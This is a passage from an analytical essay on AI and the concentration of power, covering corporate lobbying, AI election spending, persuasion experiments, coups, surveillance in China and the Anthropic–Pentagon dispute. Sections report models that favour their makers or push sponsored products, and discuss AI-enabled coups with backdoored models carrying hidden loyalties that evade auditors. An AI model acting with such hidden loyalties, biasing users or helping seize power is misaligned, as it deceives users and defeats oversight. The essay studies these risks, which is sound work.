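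Officials may also be unable to check a recommendation. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to select childcare benefit claims for review, and the officials reviewing them could not see why a claim had scored highly. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The model was only part of the cause, because much of the damage came from harsh rules. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, which shows that voters and parliament could still respond, but only years after the harm began.

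More capable AI would make its advice harder to check in one respect. If the advice were usually better than officials' own judgement, they would have good reason to follow it even when they could not see why it was right. A chess player can test an engine's advice by playing on, but a pension reform takes decades to show results, and nobody sees what the alternative would have done.

Speed could weaken elections too. If AI systems adjusted benefit rules every week, there would be about 260 versions in a five-year parliament, and voters could judge them all only once, at the next election. A legislature could insist on a slower pace, but it might hesitate in a crisis or if a rival state were moving faster.

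Some people in the British government think control is already passing to AI. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that text written by a language model has entered an act of parliament and that the Bank of England uses machine learning to inform its decisions on interest rates. Dunn's interviews, mostly with people who asked not to be named, describe a "quiet handing over of control" in the advice behind government decisions. These examples fall short of that description, because Parliament voted on the act and can amend it, and the Bank would lose control only if its committee could no longer reach a view without machine learning.

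### AI that opens up government

The same tools could make governments easier to influence. Without Consult, officials short of time might have read only some of those 50,000 responses. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and spot possible filibusters, so its staff can compare the real alternatives. AI also helped an outsider correct the experts in Estonia, where a member of the public built a tool that flagged mistakes in legislation, including one that let online casinos avoid tax and cost the state about €2 million a month. Stokel-Walker reports that the prime minister then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

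More ambitious proposals would have AI work out what the public wants. Cosmos Institute quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that AI could embody the preferences and knowledge of many or even all people in a way no human planner could. This would answer the serious complaint that voting in elections every few years conveys very little. It would also help with premise 4, since a government could no longer claim it didn't know that most people objected.

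A government that knows what people want is not obliged to do it, however, and there is no neutral way to combine preferences. Someone has to decide how much weight to give to people who care intensely, and whether to count what people say now or what they would say after hearing the arguments. Consultations can also be flooded, because AI can write responses as easily as it can read them. Chris Schmitz, a researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, suggests preventing this by letting each citizen say one thing.

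Low cost makes outside checks more practical. If a government published the responses to a consultation with personal details removed, an opposition party or a newspaper could repeat a £240 analysis with a different model and different instructions. If the polluted river appeared in their results but not in the minister's, they could ask why.

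## Rule by companies

A company's commercial power becomes power over collective decisions when lawmakers can't overrule the company, or no longer want to. AI companies could gain this power by supplying something governments can't do without, by helping to choose lawmakers, or by shaping what voters believe. Businesses have gained political power before, and governments took decades to limit it.

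### The East India Company

In 1600 Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters allowed their East India Company to wage war and govern its settlements. The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company was acting as a government in the seventeenth century, long before it ruled much of India. Its largest gains came as the Mughal empire fell apart. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal with help from bankers and a general who had turned against him. In 1765, after another Company victory, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It could then pay soldiers with Indian taxes and use them to take more territory. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) puts the Company's army at almost 200,000 men by 1803, twice the size of Britain's.

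Parliament could have stepped in sooner, but many of its members owned Company shares. A famine that began in 1769 killed at least a million people in Bengal while the Company went on collecting taxes. Parliament acted after the Company ran short of money in 1772 and needed a government loan. An act of 1773 imposed some supervision, the first real restriction since the Company won its tax rights eight years earlier. Another in 1784 put the Company's political decisions under a board that ministers controlled, and later acts ended its trading monopolies. The Crown took over the Company's rule in 1858, after a large rebellion and 93 years after the Company won its tax rights. This gave Indians no vote, because the British state kept control for itself.

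Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, cite the East India Company as an example of a private business with the powers of a state. But no AI developer has an army or territory. The Company also ruled people who lived months by ship from the parliament that could restrain it, while OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters within reach of American courts and police. The Company's growth is a closer parallel. A weak government gave it the job of collecting taxes, and the revenue made it harder to remove. An AI company that ran a tax system would get a fee instead of the taxes, but it too could become harder to replace each year.

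### The American trusts

By about 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined roughly 90% of American oil. It shipped so much that railways gave it secret discounts, which helped it undercut rivals and buy them. In 1882 the shareholders of some 40 companies handed their shares to nine trustees, who ran the companies as one. This arrangement was called a trust, and other industries copied it. Big business also had influence in the Senate, partly because state legislatures, not voters, chose senators until 1913.

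Congress outlawed monopolisation in the Sherman Act of 1890. Five years later the Supreme Court refused to apply the Act to a trust that controlled nearly all American sugar refining, because it held that manufacturing was not interstate commerce. The Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, 29 years after the agreement that created the trust. By then new oilfields and competitors had already cut the company's share of oil refining to about two-thirds.

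Antitrust law left other concentrations of power in place. In the early 1930s, eight holding companies controlled about three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry. A New Deal law of 1935 forced such groups to simplify or break up. Other New Deal laws separated ordinary banking from investment banking and protected trade unions. Passing these laws took a depression and very large majorities in Congress.

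In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that large companies had wanted much of the federal regulation of the early twentieth century, partly because they preferred it to a patchwork of harsher state laws. Many historians think he overstated the case. But some AI investors now similarly want a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

Unlike AI developers, the trusts needed huge numbers of workers, who could strike and vote. The New Deal relied on those workers for support, and advanced AI would weaken workers' leverage. Courts could divide Standard Oil's refineries and pipelines among 34 companies, whereas splitting an AI developer in two might leave each half with a complete copy of the model and half the chips, which would create a capable competitor at once. But the Standard Oil break-up came 29 years after the trust was formed, which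 is a very long time in the AI industry.

### Supplying the state and writing the rules

The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues, in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), that market power can turn into the power to set rules. As AI spreads through finance, health care and public administration, its suppliers' decisions about design, price and access start to work like public policy. Europe has some of the world's strictest digital regulations but depends heavily on foreign companies for AI infrastructure. A supplier that governments couldn't quickly replace could discourage a new law just by threatening to leave. Singh and Reuel also expect companies to use this threat, and give the example of Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7% of GDP in 2024.

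Developers also write private rules about what their models will do, and these can affect public debate without any law. For example, according to *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), an xAI executive acknowledged that someone had changed the instructions of Grok, the company's assistant, to exclude sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Private rules can also restrict governments, and Anthropic and the US Department of War had a dispute over such restrictions.

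### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any previous quarter. Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). A watchdog's total of $7.5 million is higher than the sum of these figures because the companies used different accounting methods. Older technology companies still spend as much or more, and Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

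These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, more than 4,000 times what it spent on lobbying. If it spent a hundred times as much on lobbying, the total would still be less than 2.5% of its spending on compute and infrastructure. Current lobbying figures are therefore a poor guide to how much influence AI companies could try to buy.

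Not all of this lobbying aims to prevent regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that companies have worked as hard for industrial policy that supports them as against regulation.

### The 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections but can't give money to candidates, fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million,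 by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a separate tally of $79 million for House and Senate races. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state-level races, according to *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that this race accounted for about two-fifths of the networks' spending in the primaries. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

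In the general election, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. This doesn't show that Leading the Future had more influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In close races, the money often failed. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Republicans did badly everywhere that year, though, so the money may have helped them lose by less.

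Voters had also turned against the industry. Two-thirds of those in an NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, and on the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This is strong evidence that political money can't yet buy public approval of AI. It is weaker evidence that companies lack influence over policy, because blocking a law is much easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Forty-one senators can therefore block it regardless of public opinion. Super PACs can also influence politicians without winning many races, if candidates see what happened to Bores and avoid the subject of AI.

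Funding a politician doesn't guarantee their loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million helping Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulation. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. The employees had leverage because OpenAI still needed them.

### How persuasive is AI?

Unlike advertising, which reaches people briefly, an AI assistant can argue with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well AI does this. In the first, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in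 advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Debaters coached with the AI that had beaten them were still less persuasive than it was. But when the AI had to write at human speed and in messages of human length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. This matters for control over opinion because whoever trains the model decides how careful it is with facts.

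AI was also better than professional canvassers at getting people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. There was no detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. If a tenth of a country's people had such a conversation and reacted like the participants, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points later. An assistant that most people used every day could reach far more than a tenth, but these experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked politics for a median of 14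 minutes, which many voters would never do.

Telling people what an AI is trying to do may reduce its influence on them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew that it intended to persuade them. Labelling messages as AI-generated has not had that effect, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. A company that wanted to influence voters would have a strong reason to leave out the warning about intent.

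Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns might get better systems than their opponents. Even if both sides had the same system, its supplier could decide which positions it can be used to promote. They also think cheap AI could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, and could leave people better informed if its output was accurate.

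### Whether assistants favour their makers

Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own maker than to the other companies, and this result is very unlikely to be due to chance. They found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

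On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means that a model always defends its maker and always condemns everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15. A bias of that size would be hard to notice in one conversation but could skew millions of them in the same direction. A model that openly refused to criticise its maker would do less harm, because users would know to look elsewhere.

Results from other tests are more mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models a post about the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, and varied which company the post tagged. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3% higher when the company was Anthropic. GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 4% lower when the company was Google.

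*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Meta's chatbot answered sensitive questions about Meta differently from other companies' models, while Llama 4, the open-weight version of the same model, did not. The difference probably came from something Meta added to the chatbot. Testing only the model may therefore miss bias in the app, so auditors need to test the finished product as well.

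A model's favouritism towards a company doesn't prove that the company asked for it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that another company had made them, and the models then preferred that company. This happened even with an invented company that no developer had any reason to promote. Training could therefore produce the bias by accident. An accidental bias would still help the company, which would have little commercial reason to remove it.

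Advertising gives companies a more direct reason to steer people. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 leading models, after mild encouragement from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper also reports that when users added a short request, the two OpenAI models tested stopped recommending the sponsored option, and ten open-weight models recommended it about 47 times less often. People can use this defence only if they suspect they need it. It would also help less with politics, where there is often no measure as simple as price for comparing options.

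### The critics' case

The AI Now Institute argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the growth of AI is mainly a growth in the power of a few large technology companies. It says people should ask less about whether ChatGPT is useful and more about whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. According to the institute, employers and government agencies mostly use AI on people who can't refuse it, can't see how it reached a decision and struggle to appeal. This complaint doesn't depend on the AI being advanced, since a bad system can also leave people unable to contest a decision, as happened in the Dutch benefits scandal. But when a welfare office buys a bad system, the office gains power over claimants, while the seller may gain only a customer. The institute therefore has a better case that AI shifts power towards institutions in general than that it lets companies rule.

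*AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* is by Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group. He accepts that people can easily switch between chatbots, but argues that they will find it much harder to leave a personal agent that knows their preferences and works through their bank account, email and calendar. Google, Meta and Microsoft are already building agents into products that people use every day. A dominant agent could charge sellers high commissions, steer its users' purchases and decide which news they see.

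If a rival agent is worth £5 a month more to someone, but switching takes £100 worth of time and trouble, they need 20 months to come out ahead. The first company can therefore make its agent somewhat worse, or more biased, without losing that customer. If a law required agents to hand over accounts and preferences in a standard format, and this reduced the time and trouble to £10 worth, the customer would need only two months. Von Thun proposes such a requirement, along with a duty for agents to act in their users' interests. He concedes that the market is still competitive and that many of the harms he describes have barely begun.

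### What the companies say

Some AI executives share part of this worry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. He also said in a podcast interview, quoted in Gupta's *AI power concentrated in too few hands 'almost by accident'*, that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in companies like his.

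In November 2026, after a report that many people at Anthropic wanted humanity to hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, Dario Amodei replied that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) answered that nobody had voted for the attempt to replace human workers, and that nobody would. Voters don't normally approve new technologies in advance, so prior voter approval can't be a general test of legitimacy. But Lovely has a point, since a company could take away much of people's leverage without breaking any law.

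In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It also says that Claude should not put Anthropic's interests first when deciding how to help users. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them from steering users towards an agenda of their own, even by leaving out relevant facts. In September 2026, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in promising the White House internal controls, board oversight and outside audits.

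Finke and Casper's results suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully met their own standards, whether or not anyone intended the bias. The larger weakness is that a company can rewrite its own rules. Its commitments, like those a frightened elite makes in Acemoglu and Robinson's account, are most believable while someone outside can punish it for breaking them. Publishing the rules still helps, because researchers can test models against them and journalists can report the failures.

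### Why companies may not rule

Sceptics of this risk point first to competition. Developers still overtake one another every few months, and users who distrust one assistant can ask another with different biases. The companies also disagree about what they want from the state. In 2026, executives and investors funded one super PAC network and Anthropic funded an opposing one. But competition protects the public much less where the companies agree. Both networks promote AI, for example, so neither offered much to voters who wanted less of it.

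AI companies also need other people's money. The AI Now Institute itself calls their power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", and in 2025 it said that AI had no profitable uses and that the industry was a bubble. Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast since then, but so have its costs, and it can't ignore its investors and lenders for long. The East India Company lost some of its independence when it needed a loan. But investors want returns, which may require more control over the market. Other shareholders also can't dismiss an owner who holds a majority of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

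The strongest reason to doubt that companies will rule is that states can still give them orders. In June 2026 the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Governments can also tax companies, break them up or nationalise them, and Singh and Reuel add that governments can restrict the supply of chips or cut data centres off from the electricity grid. No AI company has an equivalent power over a large state. One scholar they quote expects technology companies sometimes to "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore political power" rather than replace states.

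That is a more realistic danger than a company governing openly, and a state's legal powers are only a partial defence against it. Officials who can't run a tax system without its supplier will hesitate to cut off the supplier's electricity. A company may also have no need to defeat the state if the two want the same things. Singh and Reuel stress that governments subsidise AI companies and shield them from antitrust law, while the companies provide surveillance, weapons and economic growth in return. Such a partnership gives each side a reason to protect the other from voters.

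## Rule by states

States have the armies, police and courts that AI companies lack, but no head of state can use them alone. Orders pass through people who can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. This limits even rulers who can't be voted out, and it is separate from the leverage people get from striking or paying taxes. A state that didn't need people to carry out its orders could turn a lead in AI into control much more easily, which would strengthen premise 3.

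### When people disobey

In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders attempted a coup to stop their country from breaking up. They included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they formally commanded almost all the country's armed forces. They held the president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, denounced the coup from the Russian parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building. Officers in the KGB's special forces were unwilling to storm it, some army units went over to Yeltsin, and senior commanders stalled. The coup collapsed within three days.

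East Germany had one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history. By 1989 its security ministry, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people and used some 180,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where thousands of armed police, soldiers and militia were waiting. Local officials had no clear order from Berlin and didn't want a massacre, so they let the march go ahead. A month later a botched announcement sent crowds to the Berlin Wall, and an officer at one crossing opened the gate after failing to get useful instructions from his superiors. Even with the Stasi's extensive knowledge of the opposition, the state still depended on people being willing to shoot.

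Disobedience within an army doesn't always save protesters, because a ruler can replace one officer, though replacing most of them is hard. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. China's leaders arrested him and found other commanders, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with a 90% chance of obeying, and each decides independently. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Real commanders watch one another, so a few refusals can lead to many more. Obedience can also spread this way, because commanders may not want to be the last to join the winning side.

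Civilian officials who can't block a ruler's order can still damage the ruler politically by refusing to carry it out. In 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused an outcry, and Nixon left office within ten months.

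Stead and Hobbs point out that company leaders similarly depend on boards and senior executives. Leaders also depend on their staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The employees could have used the same leverage against him.

### What machines would change

If all 20 units in the example ran on the same AI system, they would all obey an order or all refuse it, depending on how the system's developers had trained it. An automated army could therefore be safer than a human one if its AI reliably refused illegal orders, and much more dangerous if it didn't.

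Automation would remove the need for staff in surveillance. Suppose a state wanted to read 1,000 words a day written by each of 16 million people. At four minutes per 1,000 words, this would take about 133,000 staff working eight-hour days, more than the Stasi employed in total. At an assumed price of 20 cents per million words, a language model could do the reading for $3,200 a day. It would make mistakes, but a government that wanted to frighten people might tolerate them.

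Cheap AI workers could also enforce laws that officials now mostly ignore for lack of time. A leader could have these laws enforced selectively, for example by having all of an opposition politician's tax returns and planning applications checked for errors. Each case might be lawful, and no official would have to agree to the overall plan.

Automated surveillance and automated force would matter most together. The Leipzig marchers faced a state that had plenty of information and weapons but too few people prepared to use them. Automated surveillance alone would not fix that shortage, although it might let police arrest organisers before a crowd formed.

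### The argument for AI-enabled coups

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks useful for seizing power, such as planning, persuasion and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They think the people most likely to use it in a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI companies, and that a single person might be enough to carry one out.

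Forethought's simplest case is AI that is openly loyal to whoever holds an office. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and a head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a legal argument for getting them. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry because of tension with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. A better rule would be hard to write because, in a constitutional crisis, the president, the legislature and the courts may all disagree about what the law is.

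AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about company executives, because they control how the systems are made. If AI took over most of the research, few employees would be left to notice tampering. The tampered systems might then help build their successors, including some that governments and armies later bought.

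The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials get exclusive access to the most capable AI. Institutions can check one another partly because none of them is much more capable than the rest. A president or chief executive whose AI gave far better strategic advice than the legislature, the courts and the press could get might outmanoeuvre them. That leader could plausibly cite security as a reason to keep the AI secret, and outsiders might not know how capable it was.

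These dangers could reinforce one another. For instance, someone with exclusive access to the best AI could more easily hide an AI's loyalty to them from auditors with weaker tools. Forethought thinks the risk would be highest with a single leading AI project, but still serious with several.

### Coups in established democracies

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in rich democracies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. But a country with long experience of democracy can still have a coup, as Chile did in 1973, when its armed forces overthrew an elected government after four decades of constitutional rule.

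In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some members climbed fences to get in, and within about three hours those present voted unanimously to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out and that he hadn't done it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

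Machines that obeyed President Yoon might have cleared the National Assembly chamber before legislators voted to lift martial law. But South Korea would first have had to buy the machines, put them under the president's direct command and keep them near the capital. Those steps would have taken years, and generals and legislators would have had many chances to object.

Generals also have selfish reasons to object. They don't want weapons that might malfunction or that an enemy could take over, and a president who can command machines directly has less need of generals. A 2012 US Defense Department directive required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though it did not ban autonomous weapons. Forethought expects armies to be cautious but thinks competition with rivals will make them less so. That seems likely in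 a war but much less certain in peacetime, when a delay does little harm.

Automating part of an army might be enough for a coup, since some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, but those succeeded because other forces stayed out. The plotters in Moscow in 1991 had enough tanks to take the parliament building. A few obedient machines might have taken it for them, but the plotters would then have faced an army that was already changing sides.

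Hidden loyalties in AI systems have no close precedent in the history of coups. Researchers have trained models to hide a behaviour until a trigger appears, and standard safety training did not always remove it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that such deception is currently basic and easy to discover, and that it would be hard today to plant a hidden loyalty in a prominent system without colleagues noticing. An executive would have to keep the loyalty secret through several generations of models and then through an army's own tests. Davidson et al.'s argument depends on AI replacing those colleagues and on auditors having much weaker AI than the company.

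Exclusive access depends on premise 2, and an executive would have little time to exploit a lead while companies keep overtaking one another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a ruler wins landslides through superior messaging. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also count against this scenario, because most of the effect on people's opinions faded within months, though a much more capable AI might do better.

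Coups have become less common, and the greater concern now is backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power. AI could help with this before any army had robots, and without soldiers having to obey illegal orders. For example, a president might replace staff at an election commission or a prosecutor's office with AI systems controlled by the presidency, and say this was to save money. In established democracies, this is more plausible than a sudden coup, but courts and legislatures would have more time to stop it.

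### What facial recognition did in China

China provides the best evidence on whether AI already helps governments control unrest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, combined records of almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. In the quarter after an episode of unrest, local governments significantly increased their purchases of facial-recognition AI and of the high-resolution cameras it needs.

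Measuring whether facial recognition suppressed protest was harder, because places that buy more of it may differ in other ways. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how much people protest. Weather that usually encouraged unrest had a weaker effect in places that had already bought more facial recognition. They concluded that the technology suppressed protest, but acknowledged that they could not estimate the effect directly.

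The result is persuasive but depends on news reports. If the places with the most cameras also had the strictest censorship, some protests there might have gone unreported. The study also can't show whether people protested less because they had fewer grievances or because they were more afraid, though cameras wouldn't make people more content with their government.

Companies benefited too. In the two years after winning a facial-recognition contract from the government, they produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for commercial customers. Police spending on control therefore helped pay for better AI, which the police could then buy.

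An earlier study, Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), bears more directly on premise 4. It compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Once they had the systems, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that dictators have to keep everyone fairly content when they can't tell opponents from supporters, but only have to deal with the opponents once they can identify them. This is some of the clearest evidence that a government can become less attentive to the public when technology makes people easier to control, even while it still needs their work.

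*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The imports coincided with declines in the quality of political institutions but may not have caused them, because a government that has decided to crack down might buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time.

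Language models have added new uses for AI in surveillance. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to help develop a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests in Western countries. Singh and Reuel cite reports that Chinese authorities have built DeepSeek's models into mass surveillance systems. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes Chinese authorities using AI in policing, courts and prisons. These reports show that the technology is spreading, but none measures its effect on unrest as Beraja and colleagues did.

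Surveillance also has limits, and even a government that is excellent at it may change course when enough people object at once. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against strict Covid rules, despite the cameras. Police later used phone data to track some of them down. The government dropped most of the rules within weeks, though the economic cost and the spread of the virus had also made them hard to sustain.

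### Companies and states as partners

The Chinese contracts strengthened both the state and its suppliers. Singh and Reuel argue that writers on AI too often treat states and companies only as rivals. They describe four kinds of relationship, based on whether the state or the company acts and whether the action increases or reduces the other's power, and give an example of each. Their framework leaves out the public, which can lose influence whether the state or the company gains power.

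| Relationship | Case | Who gained a say | Did the public gain one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State strengthens companies | The Trump administration cut AI rules and backed Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres | AI companies | No, beyond having elected the president |
| State restrains companies | The EU passed digital and AI laws, some with fines of up to 6% of turnover | Regulators | A little, since users can contest decisions to remove their posts |
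| Company strengthens state | DeepSeek censors political topics, and officials use its models for surveillance | The Chinese state | No |
| Company weakens state | Meta's platforms carried Russian propaganda to American voters and dissent to Russians | Propagandists and dissidents | Some Russians did, until Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022 |

Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they can't measure how much power is transferred, and note that the direction of transfer can reverse over time. A government that uses a company's AI to watch its citizens gains power at first, but may later be unable to govern without the company.

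### Anthropic and the Department of War

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department involved two of these relationships. In July 2025 Anthropic had become one of four AI companies with contracts worth up to $200 million each from the department, which the Trump administration now also calls the Department of War. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026), it considered current models too unreliable for such weapons and believed such surveillance would violate Americans' rights. The department insisted on "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

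On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Four days later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared the company a supply chain risk. His department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

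Anthropic sued in two courts, which applied different laws. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation, made under a law that covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She held that a company enforcing contract terms in good faith did not fit that description. She also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

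On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this did not require a bad motive and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough.

The appeals ruling matters because rulers are checked by their need for people who might refuse to obey. In an automated army, the closest equivalent to an officer who refuses some orders would be a model trained to refuse them. If the ruling stands, a supplier that builds in refusals the department hasn't accepted could lose its defence business. The department has a serious case, though. Voters didn't choose Anthropic's executives, and an army can't plan around a supplier that may decide mid-war what its product will do.

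Anthropic's refusal also did little to keep AI from the military. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Like China's leaders in 1989, the Pentagon could replace one objector. Suppliers would limit a government much more if most of them refused the same things.

In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations warn that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". They say that Hegseth announced his decision first and found reasons for it later. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ.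 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

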